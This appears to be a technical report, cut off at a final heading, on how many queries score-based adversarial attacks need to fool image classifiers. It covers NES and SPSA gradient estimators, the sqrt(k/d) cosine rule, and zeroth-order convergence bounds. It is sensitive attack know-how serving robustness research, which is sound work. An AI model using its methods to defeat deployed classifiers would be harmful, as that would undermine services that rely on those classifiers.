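# Query complexity of score-based (zeroth-order) attacks and their gap to white-box attacks

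## What is a score-based attack, and how is its cost counted?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, a person usually can't see the change, but the network no longer names the right class. An attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. The best-known attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Computing the gradient exactly requires the network's weights, which companies that sell image recognition mostly keep private.

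In a score-based attack, the attacker submits an image, reads the score that the classifier returns for each class, and uses the scores to choose the next image. Each submission is a query, and the attack's cost is the number of queries. It is hard to give a typical figure. In *ZOO* (2017), Chen, Zhang and colleagues calculated that measuring a single gradient of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, pixel by pixel would take more than half a million queries. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues fooled the same kind of network after 197 queries on average.

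### What counts as an adversarial example

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks anyone who proposes a defense to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. The goal is usually untargeted, meaning any wrong class will do. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class.

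Let x be an image with d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let y be its true class. The classifier returns a score $f_k(x)$ for every class k and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example within radius ε is a valid image x′ that is at most ε away from x and that the classifier assigns to a class other than y.

Most papers measure the distance with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity radius of 0.05 lets the attacker change every value by up to 5% of the full range. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image changes little. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues used radii of 0.05 for l-infinity and 5 for l2. The l2 radius is the larger number, but it allows a smaller change when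 the change is spread evenly over the image. On a 224-by-224 colour image, an l2 change of 5 comes to about 0.013 per value, while a change of 0.05 at every value has an l2 length of about 19.

Carlini and colleagues concede that neither norm matches what a real adversary could do to an image. They defend the norms as precise enough to test against, and think a model that fails under them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threats.

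The dimension d counts colour channels separately. Four values cover most published experiments:

| Data | Image size | d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), usual size | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 |
| ImageNet, as Inception v3 takes it | 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 |

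### The margin loss and projected gradient descent

Whether the classifier errs is a yes-or-no matter, and a search needs something that changes by degrees. Most score-based attacks use the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest other score:

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

If a small change takes L from 0.60 to 0.55, the predicted class stays the same, but the attacker knows that the change helped. Once L drops below zero, the classifier is wrong and the attack can stop. The attack therefore minimizes L(x′) while keeping x′ within ε of x and every pixel value between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack on class t, the loss becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t.

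Scores can be logits or probabilities. A network's last layer produces one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The choice matters in practice because the probabilities barely change when the network is very confident. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) computed a targeted margin both ways on MNIST, with full access to the network. With random target classes and projected descent, the probability version succeeded on 74% of images and the logit version on all of them. An attacker who receives complete, unrounded probabilities can avoid this problem, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

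With exact gradients, the standard way to solve the minimization is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. For the l-infinity norm, one step on the margin loss is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in each of the d pixel values. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount η, the step size. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) point out in *Prior Convictions* that among all steps of a given l-infinity length, the sign vector is the one best aligned with the gradient. For the l2 norm, the best-aligned step is the gradient itself, divided by its length. The projection Π then enforces the constraints,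 which under l-infinity means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1. Papers write the same step with a plus sign if their loss rises as the classifier gets worse, as cross-entropy does.

A typical run takes few steps. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, used 20 steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on a 0–255 pixel scale.

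PGD may not find the worst image in the ball, because the loss of a neural network has many local optima. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Gradients, scores and labels

A white-box attacker knows the model and can compute exact gradients. A score-based attacker sees some or all of the class scores. A label-only (or decision-based) attacker sees only the predicted class.

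Computing a gradient takes only two passes through the network, a forward pass to get the scores and a backward pass to get all d slopes, one per input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, therefore counts each gradient step as two queries. A score query takes one forward pass and returns 10 numbers on CIFAR-10 or 1,000 on ImageNet, which the margin loss reduces to one. Chen and colleagues calculated that recovering all the slopes from such values would take 536,406 queries on Inception v3, because the attacker would have to nudge each of its 268,203 inputs up and down in turn. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is about an hour and a half for one gradient, and PGD needs a new one at every step. Attackers therefore make a rough estimate from far fewer queries or use no gradient at all.

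In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. They restricted the attacker's access to the model's output step by step and measured the effect of each restriction. The first row below comes from Moon and colleagues, who later ran PGD on the same architecture at the same radius.

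| What the attacker sees | Numbers per reply | Cost per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 268,203 | 200 PGD steps | 100% |
| Scores of all classes | 1,000 | 11,550 queries (median) | 99.2% |
| Top class and its score | 1, plus a label | 49,624 queries (median) | 93.6% |
| Top class only | a label | 2.7 million queries (median) | 90% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it gives a fixed number of steps on a different sample of images. The label-only figure is also based on 100 images, while the others are based on 1,000. The differences between the rows are large enough to hold despite these mismatches. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, but the order hasn't changed. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that finding one adversarial example takes dozens of queries with scores and thousands with only labels.

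In principle, a white-box attacker can always do at least as well as a score-based one, because anyone with the weights can run the network forward, read the scores and ignore the gradient. So when a score-based attack beats PGD, PGD was not the strongest white-box attack available. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to attackers but adversarial examples still exist.

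Some attackers also have a substitute model of their own and use its gradients to guide the search. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that the best score-based attacks in their benchmark, *BlackboxBench*, worked this way. These attacks have low query counts partly because the counts exclude work done on the substitute. Andriushchenko and colleagues left such attacks out of their comparison, and noted that training a substitute is especially demanding at the scale of ImageNet.

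### Counting queries

One query is one image submitted and one vector of scores returned, so a batch of 50 images counts as 50 queries. An attack that estimates a gradient by comparing the current image with m nearby ones uses m + 1 queries per step. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes such an estimator but counts one query per step in its analysis. This is harmless in an argument about how many steps an attacker needs, but anyone who read the result as the total number of queries would underestimate that total.

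Queries can also cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2018 that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

Experimenters limit each attack to a query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per image. Under the usual rule, as stated in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attack succeeds if it finds an allowed image with a negative margin loss before the budget runs out, and otherwise fails. The budget for untargeted attacks on ImageNet is usually 10,000 queries. Moon and colleagues allowed 20,000 against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, and 100,000 for targeted attacks on ImageNet. A larger budget tends to raise both the success rate and the average number of queries, because the extra successes are attacks that needed more queries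 than the smaller budget allowed.

### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of images on which the attack works, usually counting only those the classifier got right before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images and an attack at some radius turns 54 of those into errors. The success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%, and robust accuracy is 36%. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. Their definition counts the ten images that were wrong from the start as successes, which makes the success rate 64%.

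Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. Finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so a figure of 36% means that the model classified 36% of inputs correctly under this attack, and a better attack might lower that figure.

The average number of queries is easier to misread. Papers normally compute it over successful attacks only, since a failed attack has no finishing time. Suppose two attacks are run on ten images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A solves eight images in 100 queries each and fails on the other two. Attack B solves the same eight in 50 queries each and the other two in 4,000 each. B is better on every image, yet A's mean over its successes is 100, while B's is (8 × 50 + 2 × 4,000) / 10 = 840. B looks more than eight times slower because its mean includes the two images on which A failed. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries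 reverses the ranking, with means of 2,080 for A and 840 for B.

This happens in Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison of their Square Attack with an earlier method, SimBA-DCT, on Inception v3 under the l2 norm. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1% of images, while SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and failed on 35.5%. On the images that these two attacks and a third all solved, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

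The median, the number of queries by which half the successful attacks have finished, is less affected by a few images that need very many queries. In the toy example it ranks the attacks correctly, with 100 queries for A and 50 for B. But it still depends on which images are included, and Square Attack's median fell from 385 to 181 on the shared images. When the comparison is restricted to shared images, the weakest attack in the group largely determines which images remain, and these tend to be the easy ones. A curve of success rate against number of queries leaves out the least information, and Moon and colleagues plot one for each of their main experiments.

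### Notation

Throughout this report, ε means the radius, as it normally does in work on adversarial examples. In optimization theory, ε is usually the accuracy, or how close a method must come to its target before it may stop. We write the accuracy as τ, so a bound given as d/ε² queries in an optimization paper appears here as d/τ² and is unrelated to how far a pixel may move. The probe size, μ, is the length of the small step used to measure a change in the loss.

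Attack papers also differ in their notation. Javeri and colleagues write R for the radius and ε for the largest gap between the true loss and the one their defense exposes, while Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues write σ for the probe size.

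## How good a gradient can be estimated from a limited number of queries?

In late 2026, Javeri and colleagues still listed gradient estimation as one of the two common approaches to score-based attacks, along with random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss falls. The quality of a gradient estimate depends mainly on the number of measurements divided by the input dimension d, and for a large image that ratio is tiny.

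### Finite differences, one pixel value at a time

The textbook method raises a single pixel value by a small amount μ, queries the new image, and divides the change in the loss by μ:

$$\text{slope in pixel value } i \;\approx\; \frac{L(x + \mu e_i) - L(x)}{\mu}$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. All d slopes share the same starting value L(x), so the full gradient takes d + 1 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry calculate that this is 268,204 queries for Inception v3. Chen and colleagues' figure of 536,406 is about twice as large because it assumes central differences, which also lower each input value by μ in turn and divide the difference between the two losses by 2μ. The second query makes the estimate more accurate because constant curvature changes both losses by the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

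### Random directions, NES and SPSA

Instead of one pixel value, the attacker can change all of them at once along a random direction u. The loss difference then measures the slope along u, and multiplying that number by u turns it into a crude gradient estimate. Averaging over k directions gives the random-direction two-point estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

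This estimator takes k + 1 queries. For small μ, each term is close to $(u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$, where g is the true gradient. If $u_i$ is a uniformly random unit vector, the average of this expression is g/d, which points exactly along the gradient. But a single term points along $u_i$ or directly away from it, and in high dimensions $u_i$ is usually almost perpendicular to g, so any one estimate is very noisy.

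Natural evolution strategies, or NES, arrive at almost the same formula from another starting point. NES considers the average loss over a Gaussian cloud of images centred on x, and asks how this average changes when the centre moves. The average is an integral of the loss times the Gaussian density, and moving the centre changes only the density. Its derivative is known exactly, so the loss itself never has to be differentiated:

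$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\mu u)\big] = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\mu u)\,u\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Estimating the right-hand side from a handful of samples would give mostly noise, because each sample contains the term L(x)u/μ, which averages to zero but grows without limit as μ shrinks. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, who brought NES to adversarial examples, therefore query in pairs, at x + μu and x − μu, and subtract, which cancels L(x). The result, as they note, is a central difference along a random Gaussian direction. Their attack feeds the sign of the estimate into PGD. With B queries in total and n per estimate, it can take B/n steps. The original method in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) also adapts the shape of the Gaussian during the search, while the attack keeps it spherical, with a fixed width.

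Spall introduced SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) in a 1992 paper. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) turned it into an attack. The attacker draws a random direction whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, takes a central difference along it, and averages over a batch of such directions. Strictly, SPSA divides the difference by each entry of the direction instead of multiplying, but the result is the same for ±1. The theory behind SPSA excludes Gaussian entries because some are close to zero and have very large reciprocals. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and Chen and colleagues' method, and thought the choice among the three relatively unimportant. The calculation below supports that view for the quality of the gradient estimates from NES and SPSA.

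### How long should the probe be?

The formulas above assume a small μ, but an attacker can make μ too small.

Long probes suffer from curvature. Let β be the smoothness constant of the loss, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that a one-sided difference along a direction of length 1 is then off by at most βμ/2. Short probes suffer from errors in the scores. If rounding or noise can shift each reading of the loss by up to ν, the difference of two readings can be off by 2ν, and dividing by μ magnifies the error. Together:

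$$\text{error in one slope} \;\le\; \frac{\beta\mu}{2} + \frac{2\nu}{\mu}$$

The sum reaches its minimum of $2\sqrt{\beta\nu}$ when the two parts are equal, at $\mu = 2\sqrt{\nu/\beta}$. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) works out this trade-off for a range of estimators. For central differences, the curvature error shrinks with $\mu^2$ instead of $\mu$, so the attacker can use a longer probe, proportional to the cube root of $\nu$.

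Suppose a service rounds its scores to four decimal places. Each score can be off by 0.00005, so the margin loss, a difference of two scores, can be off by 0.0001. If β is 1, the best one-sided probe has length 0.02, and its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.02. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 268,203 pixel values, each slope is only about 0.002, a tenth of that bound. The bound is a worst case, and rounding errors partly cancel over many probes. It is also idealized, because the margin loss has kinks wherever the runner-up class changes, and no finite β holds across a kink. In practice, attackers tune the probe length μ by trial.

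Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, used a probe of length $0.0001\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.05 on Inception v3, which changes a typical pixel value by 0.0001. (Gaussian and ±1 directions have length about $\sqrt{d}$, so they move the image about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as the μ in the formula.) Such a probe works only if the model receives it intact. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a text-recognition model through a pipeline that rounds every pixel value to 8 bits and then compresses the image as a JPEG. Neighbouring 8-bit levels are 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase a change of 0.0001, and Sun and colleagues had to make their probes large enough to survive the pipeline.

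### The square-root-of-k/d rule

We now assume that each probe returns the exact slope along its direction. The natural measure of an estimate's quality is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A short step along the estimate lowers the loss by the cosine times the reduction from an equally long step along the true gradient.

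Take k random directions of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another. Extend them to a full set of d perpendicular axes, and scale g to length 1. The squares of its d coordinates along these axes add up to 1. The axes have a random orientation, so no coordinate is special and each square averages 1/d. The attacker has measured k of the coordinates. Adding up the measured parts gives the projection of g onto the space that the k directions span, and the squared cosine between g and its projection is the sum of the k measured squares. Its average is therefore exactly k/d, as Cheng, Wu and Zhu also show, and

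$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{k/d}$$

With k = 100, any one estimate typically falls within about 7% of this value.

Attackers usually draw their directions independently instead of making them perpendicular. For that case, Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/(d+k-1)}$. The same calculation gives an identical expression for ±1 directions and $\sqrt{k/(d+k+1)}$ for Gaussian ones. When k is far below d, all of these nearly equal the cosine for perpendicular directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

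| d | Cosine with k = 100 | Directions for cosine 0.1 | Directions for cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.36 | 8 | 196 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.18 | 31 | 768 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet, 224 × 224) | 0.026 | 1,505 | 37,632 |
| 268,203 (ImageNet, Inception v3) | 0.019 | 2,682 | 67,051 |

On Inception v3, an estimate from 100 directions makes an angle of 88.9 degrees with the true gradient, a cosine of 0.019. Central differences take two queries per direction, so 100 queries cover only 50 directions and the cosine falls to 0.014.

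Measuring along random directions is, on average, no more accurate per measurement than measuring single pixel values. If the attacker measures the slopes of 100 randomly chosen pixel values and sets the rest to zero, the squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that those 100 values hold, which also averages 100/d. Coordinate-wise differences seem to need so many queries because people usually quote the number needed for the whole gradient. Random directions are more reliable, however. If a few pixel values hold most of the gradient, a random sample of pixel values will usually miss them, while every random direction captures a little of every pixel value's slope.

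Random directions are a worse choice than perpendicular ones for an attacker who wants an accurate gradient. With k independent Gaussian directions, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/k times the squared length of g. Reducing the error to a quarter of that squared length takes about 4d directions, while d perpendicular directions give the gradient exactly. Berahas and colleagues prove that an accurate gradient requires a number of random directions that grows at least in proportion to d, and conclude that these methods offer no advantage over finite differences in standard optimization algorithms. Attackers can still use random directions because they don't need an accurate gradient.

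### Does the cost depend on the dimension?

Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the query cost of their random-direction estimator is "independent of the image dimension". They use the Gaussian estimator described above, but their attack sees only the text that the model reads off a page, so they compute the loss from that text's similarity to a reference text. The abstract's claim is true of a single step, because each estimate takes 2k queries whatever the size of the page. They also make two stronger claims. The first is that the total, about (2k + 1)T queries for T steps, doesn't scale with resolution. The second, in a diagram caption, is that the estimate aligns with the true gradient using a number of queries independent of d.

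The attacker may choose k and T freely, but how much a given number of queries achieves depends on d, so both of these claims are wrong in general. On a colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 100 directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.006. Unless the loss has some special structure, the attacker has to make up for a poorer estimate with more directions per step or more steps. Berahas and colleagues point out that methods using two function values per step have to take steps d times smaller than methods using accurate gradients, so they need about d times as many. The exact convergence rates depend on further assumptions about the loss. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) also described the plain estimator as one that "scales poorly with the dimension".

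A bound in the paper that introduced NES attacks may cause confusion. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, a result about random projections, to show that the squared length of their estimate is within a factor 1 ± δ of the true value once the number of samples exceeds a multiple of 1/δ². This bound does not depend on d, but it covers only length, and strictly the length of the list of k measured slopes after rescaling. Length can be estimated with few queries. Cheng, Dong and colleagues use 10, which by the usual statistics gives an error of roughly 20%. A vector of the right length can still point almost anywhere, and estimating the direction takes a number of queries proportional to d.

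### Could a better estimator beat the rule?

NES is one way to estimate the gradient from query results, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ask how well any method could do. Their gradient estimation problem is to find a unit vector $\hat g$ that maximizes the expected inner product with the true gradient, given a limited number of loss queries. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier results.

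Every finite difference yields the inner product of g with a known direction, which is one linear equation in d unknowns. Stack the k directions as the rows of a matrix A and the k measured slopes in a vector y, and the equations read Ag = y. With k below d they have infinitely many solutions. The least-squares method picks the shortest. With the directions scaled to length about 1, and ignoring a constant factor, the two estimates are

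$$\hat g_{\text{LSQ}} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^{\top}y$$

The least-squares estimate is the projection of g onto the span of the directions. NES omits the factor $(AA^\top)^{-1}$, which corrects for overlap between directions. Random directions overlap little when k is far below d, so $AA^\top$ is close to the identity matrix and the correction changes little.

Theorem 1 of the paper is meant to make this precise. With probability at least 1 − p,

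$$\langle \hat g_{\text{LSQ}}, g\rangle - \langle \hat g_{\text{NES}}, g\rangle \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{d}\,\log^3\!\big(\tfrac{k}{p}\big)}\right)\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The theorem is true but much weaker than it looks. For d = 300,000, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry evaluate the right-hand side as 5/4 of ‖g‖² with 100 queries and 1/2 of ‖g‖² with 10. The difference on the left can never exceed ‖g‖², so the bound for 100 queries is trivial. The bound for 10 queries isn't much better, because each of the two inner products is typically about (k/d)‖g‖², or 0.00003 of ‖g‖². The bound is loose because a step in the proof bounds a sum of k terms as though it had d terms. Replacing d with k in that step multiplies the bound by k/d, which is enough to show that the relative difference between the estimators vanishes as k/d shrinks.

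The cosines with the true gradient show more directly that the two methods are nearly equivalent. The cosine is √(k/d) for least squares and √(k/(d + k − 1)) for NES with k independent random directions in d dimensions. With 100 directions, the NES cosine is lower than the least-squares cosine by about 0.02% on Inception v3 and 1.6% on CIFAR-10.

Theorems 2 and 3 give two limited senses in which least squares is optimal. Under Theorem 2, if the measured slopes contain independent Gaussian errors of equal size, no unbiased estimator of g has a smaller variance than least squares. This applies when there are as many directions as unknowns. With fewer directions, no estimator can be unbiased for every possible gradient, because a component of g perpendicular to all the directions does not affect the measurements. Under Theorem 3, from a 1994 paper by Meir, when k is far below d, the shortest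 solution has the smallest variance among the estimators that reproduce the measured slopes exactly.

Noisy function values make the gradient even harder to estimate. Alabdulkareem and Honorio (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, prove that any estimator based on T noisy function values has an error of at least order √(d/T). T must therefore grow at least in proportion to d to keep the error fixed.

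Theorems 2 and 3 take the matrix A as given, so they leave open whether a better choice of directions would help. A symmetry argument answers this when every orientation of the gradient g is equally likely. After k exact measurements, the attacker knows the part of g inside the span of the measured directions and nothing about the orientation of the rest. Any component of the guess outside the span is as likely to point against the unseen part of g as along it, so the projection of g onto the span is the best guess. Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that no other vector built from the measurements has a higher squared cosine with g. Choosing each direction adaptively doesn't help either, because every new perpendicular direction captures the same share of the unseen part on average. No method can therefore achieve an expected squared cosine above k/d.

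The results above all assume that nothing is known about the gradient beforehand. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry state that their optimality results hold for a "truly arbitrary and completely unknown vector". They then argue that gradients on real images are partly predictable, and use this to build a better attack.

### From cosines to queries in a linear model

A toy model turns the cosine rule into a number of queries. It is an illustration, not a published result.

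Suppose the loss is exactly linear around the image, and ignore the limits on pixel values. Let r be the length of the smallest l2 change that fools the classifier. This change runs straight down the gradient. Along a direction with cosine c, the loss falls only c times as fast, so the attacker has to go a distance r/c. The radius allows ε, which means that c has to be at least r/ε. Setting √(k/d) equal to r/ε gives

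$$k \approx d\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

For Inception v3, if the image needs only a twentieth of the allowed radius, k is 268,203/400, or about 670 directions. If it needs half the radius, k is about 67,000. A tenfold difference in r/ε makes a hundredfold difference in the number of queries, so the same attack on the same network can need few queries for one image and impractically many for another. The figure of 67,000 assumes perpendicular directions or least squares. Plain averaging over independent directions would take about 89,000, since k is no longer small compared with d.

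In this model, the attacker does equally well using its directions for one good estimate or for many bad ones. If it takes T steps of equal length, each estimated from k fresh directions, the components along the gradient add up in proportion to T, while the sideways components are random and their combined length grows only as √T. The cosine between the total movement and the gradient is therefore √(Tk/d), the same as for a single estimate from Tk directions.

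Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran a plain random-direction attack on Inception v3 as a baseline, with 50 directions per step, steps of length 2, and a generous l2 radius of 16.4. The attack succeeded on 97.7% of images and averaged 1,309 queries on those, or about 26 steps. The rule gives each step a cosine of 0.014 with the true gradient, so 26 steps move the image by about 0.7 in the useful direction, within a total displacement of about 10. More than 99% of the perturbation's squared length did not help the attack, but the radius was large enough to allow it.

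The success of an l-infinity attack depends on how well the signs of the estimate match those of the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, a sign step estimated from k directions achieves about √(k/d) of the effect of a perfect one, so the same count applies. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a single step needs to be. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and the others a random sign, and took one step of size 0.05. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Under the bell-curve assumption, a sign step 20% as effective as a perfect one needs about 0.04d directions, or about 10,700 for Inception v3's input size.

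In the linear model, no method can succeed with essentially fewer than d(r/ε)² queries when the gradient g is randomly oriented. Each query returns one more inner product with g, and by the symmetry argument, k queries can't raise the expected squared cosine above k/d. Using fewer queries requires either a nonlinear loss, so that queries elsewhere in the ball reveal something new, or some advance knowledge of the gradient's direction.

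## How does image dimension enter the convergence guarantees?

In the linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so an attacker can keep refining one estimate of it. A real loss function is curved, so its gradient changes as the attack moves and earlier measurements become outdated. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds the number of evaluations a method needs even though the gradient changes. Nearly all the guarantees for zeroth-order methods contain the dimension d, usually as a linear factor.

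### Where the factor d comes from

Suppose the loss L is smooth with constant β, meaning as before that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Ignore the limits on the image for now. Smoothness then bounds the loss after any step v:

$$L(x+v) \;\le\; L(x) + g\cdot v + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent takes the step v = −ηg. The right-hand side is lowest at η = 1/β, which guarantees that the loss falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). Let Δ be the starting loss minus its lowest possible value. While the gradient is longer than τ, each step lowers the loss by at least τ²/(2β). The loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so gradient descent reaches a gradient of length τ or less within 2βΔ/τ² steps.

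Now replace g with a two-point estimate from a single Gaussian direction u. With a very short probe, the estimate is $\hat g = (u\cdot g)\,u$. It equals g on average, so the middle term of the bound is as helpful as before. The last term is the problem, because the estimate is much longer than the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 = (d+2)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Almost all of this length is sideways movement, which averages out over many steps but adds to the curvature term at each one. The expected loss after a step is at most

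$$L(x) - \eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\eta^2 (d+2)\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The best η is now 1/(β(d+2)), about d times smaller than for gradient descent, and the guaranteed fall in the loss at each step shrinks by the same factor. Reaching a gradient of length τ therefore takes up to 2β(d+2)Δ/τ² steps. Each step uses two evaluations, so the total number of evaluations is on the order of d/τ².

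Averaging k directions per step hardly changes this. The mean squared length falls to (1 + (d+1)/k)‖g‖², which allows longer steps, but each step now costs k + 1 queries. The total is

$$\frac{2\beta\Delta}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{(k+1)(k+d+1)}{k}$$

The second fraction is about 2d for k = 1 and falls to a minimum of just over d near k = √d. On Inception v3, any k from 10 to about 26,000 gives a value within roughly 10% of the minimum. This agrees with the linear model, where the attacker could also divide its directions freely among steps.

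### Probe length and noise

In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov (2011; journal version with Spokoiny, 2017) proved a bound of order d/τ² for smooth non-convex losses. The proof allows for probes of finite length and uses a step of 1/(4(d+4)β), about a quarter of the ideal step.

The factor d also appeared in Nesterov's experiments. On a quadratic test function, plain gradient descent took 7,654 steps to reach the finest accuracy tested, while the random-direction method took about 31,000d steps, roughly 4d times as many. The factor of four matches that method's cautious step size.

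The convergence guarantee also requires very short probes. The Gaussian probe size μ can be at most of order τ/(βd), which for Inception v3 with τ = 0.1 and β = 1 is about 0.0000004 per pixel value. If the gradient has length τ, such a probe changes the loss by about 0.00000004. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, so the change could be lost to rounding if the probability is stored in that format. Attackers use much longer probes, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

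*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) gives all the constants and allows for noise. Without noise, its bound is 24(d+4)βΔ/τ² steps, 12 times the idealized count above. With noise, the number of evaluations grows as d/τ⁴. The paper states these results as n/ε and n/ε², where n is the dimension and ε bounds the squared length of the gradient, so its ε is τ² here.

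This theorem covers noisy evaluations only when both evaluations in a pair share the same random draw, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference. A classifier that adds fresh noise to every reply doesn't satisfy this condition.

### Convex losses and kinks

If the loss is convex, a method can approach the global minimum, and τ becomes the remaining gap in the loss. For smooth convex losses and exact loss values, Nesterov proves a query bound of order d/τ, and an accelerated method improves it to d/√τ.

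Smoothness is a strong assumption for an image classifier because the margin loss has kinks, and networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, add many more. A weaker condition is that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most G times the distance moved.

Kinks can make the one-sided estimator much worse. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (Shamir, 2015) gives the example of ‖x‖ at its minimum, x = 0. Every probe of length μ raises the function by μ, so the one-sided estimate, scaled to be correct on average for smooth functions, always has squared length d². A central difference returns zero because the function is equally high on both sides.

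Nesterov and Spokoiny report in their abstract that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as gradient methods, for both smooth and nonsmooth problems. In the 2011 version, however, Nesterov obtains this factor for nonsmooth losses only if the method receives exact directional derivatives. With finite differences, the factor rises to d².

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) removed the extra d, up to logarithmic factors, by adding a second random perturbation. Shamir then showed that central differences are enough. Either way, the error after T steps is of order √(d/T), so reaching error τ takes on the order of d/τ² evaluations. With gradients, the error is of order √(1/T), which is smaller by a factor of √d, so zeroth-order methods need about d times as many steps to reach the same error.

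When the values are exact, an older method by Protasov needs about d² evaluations, times logarithmic factors, however small τ is. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares this bound with the two-point method's and proves that no method can do much better than the smaller of the two. Without the logarithmic factors, the two bounds are equal at τ = 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for Inception v3 when the radius and G are both 1. At looser accuracies, such as 0.1, the two-point method needs fewer evaluations.

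The loss of a ReLU network is generally neither smooth nor convex, and none of these guarantees covers that case. For such losses, Nesterov bounds only the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, and the bound grows as d³.

### One noisy evaluation at a time

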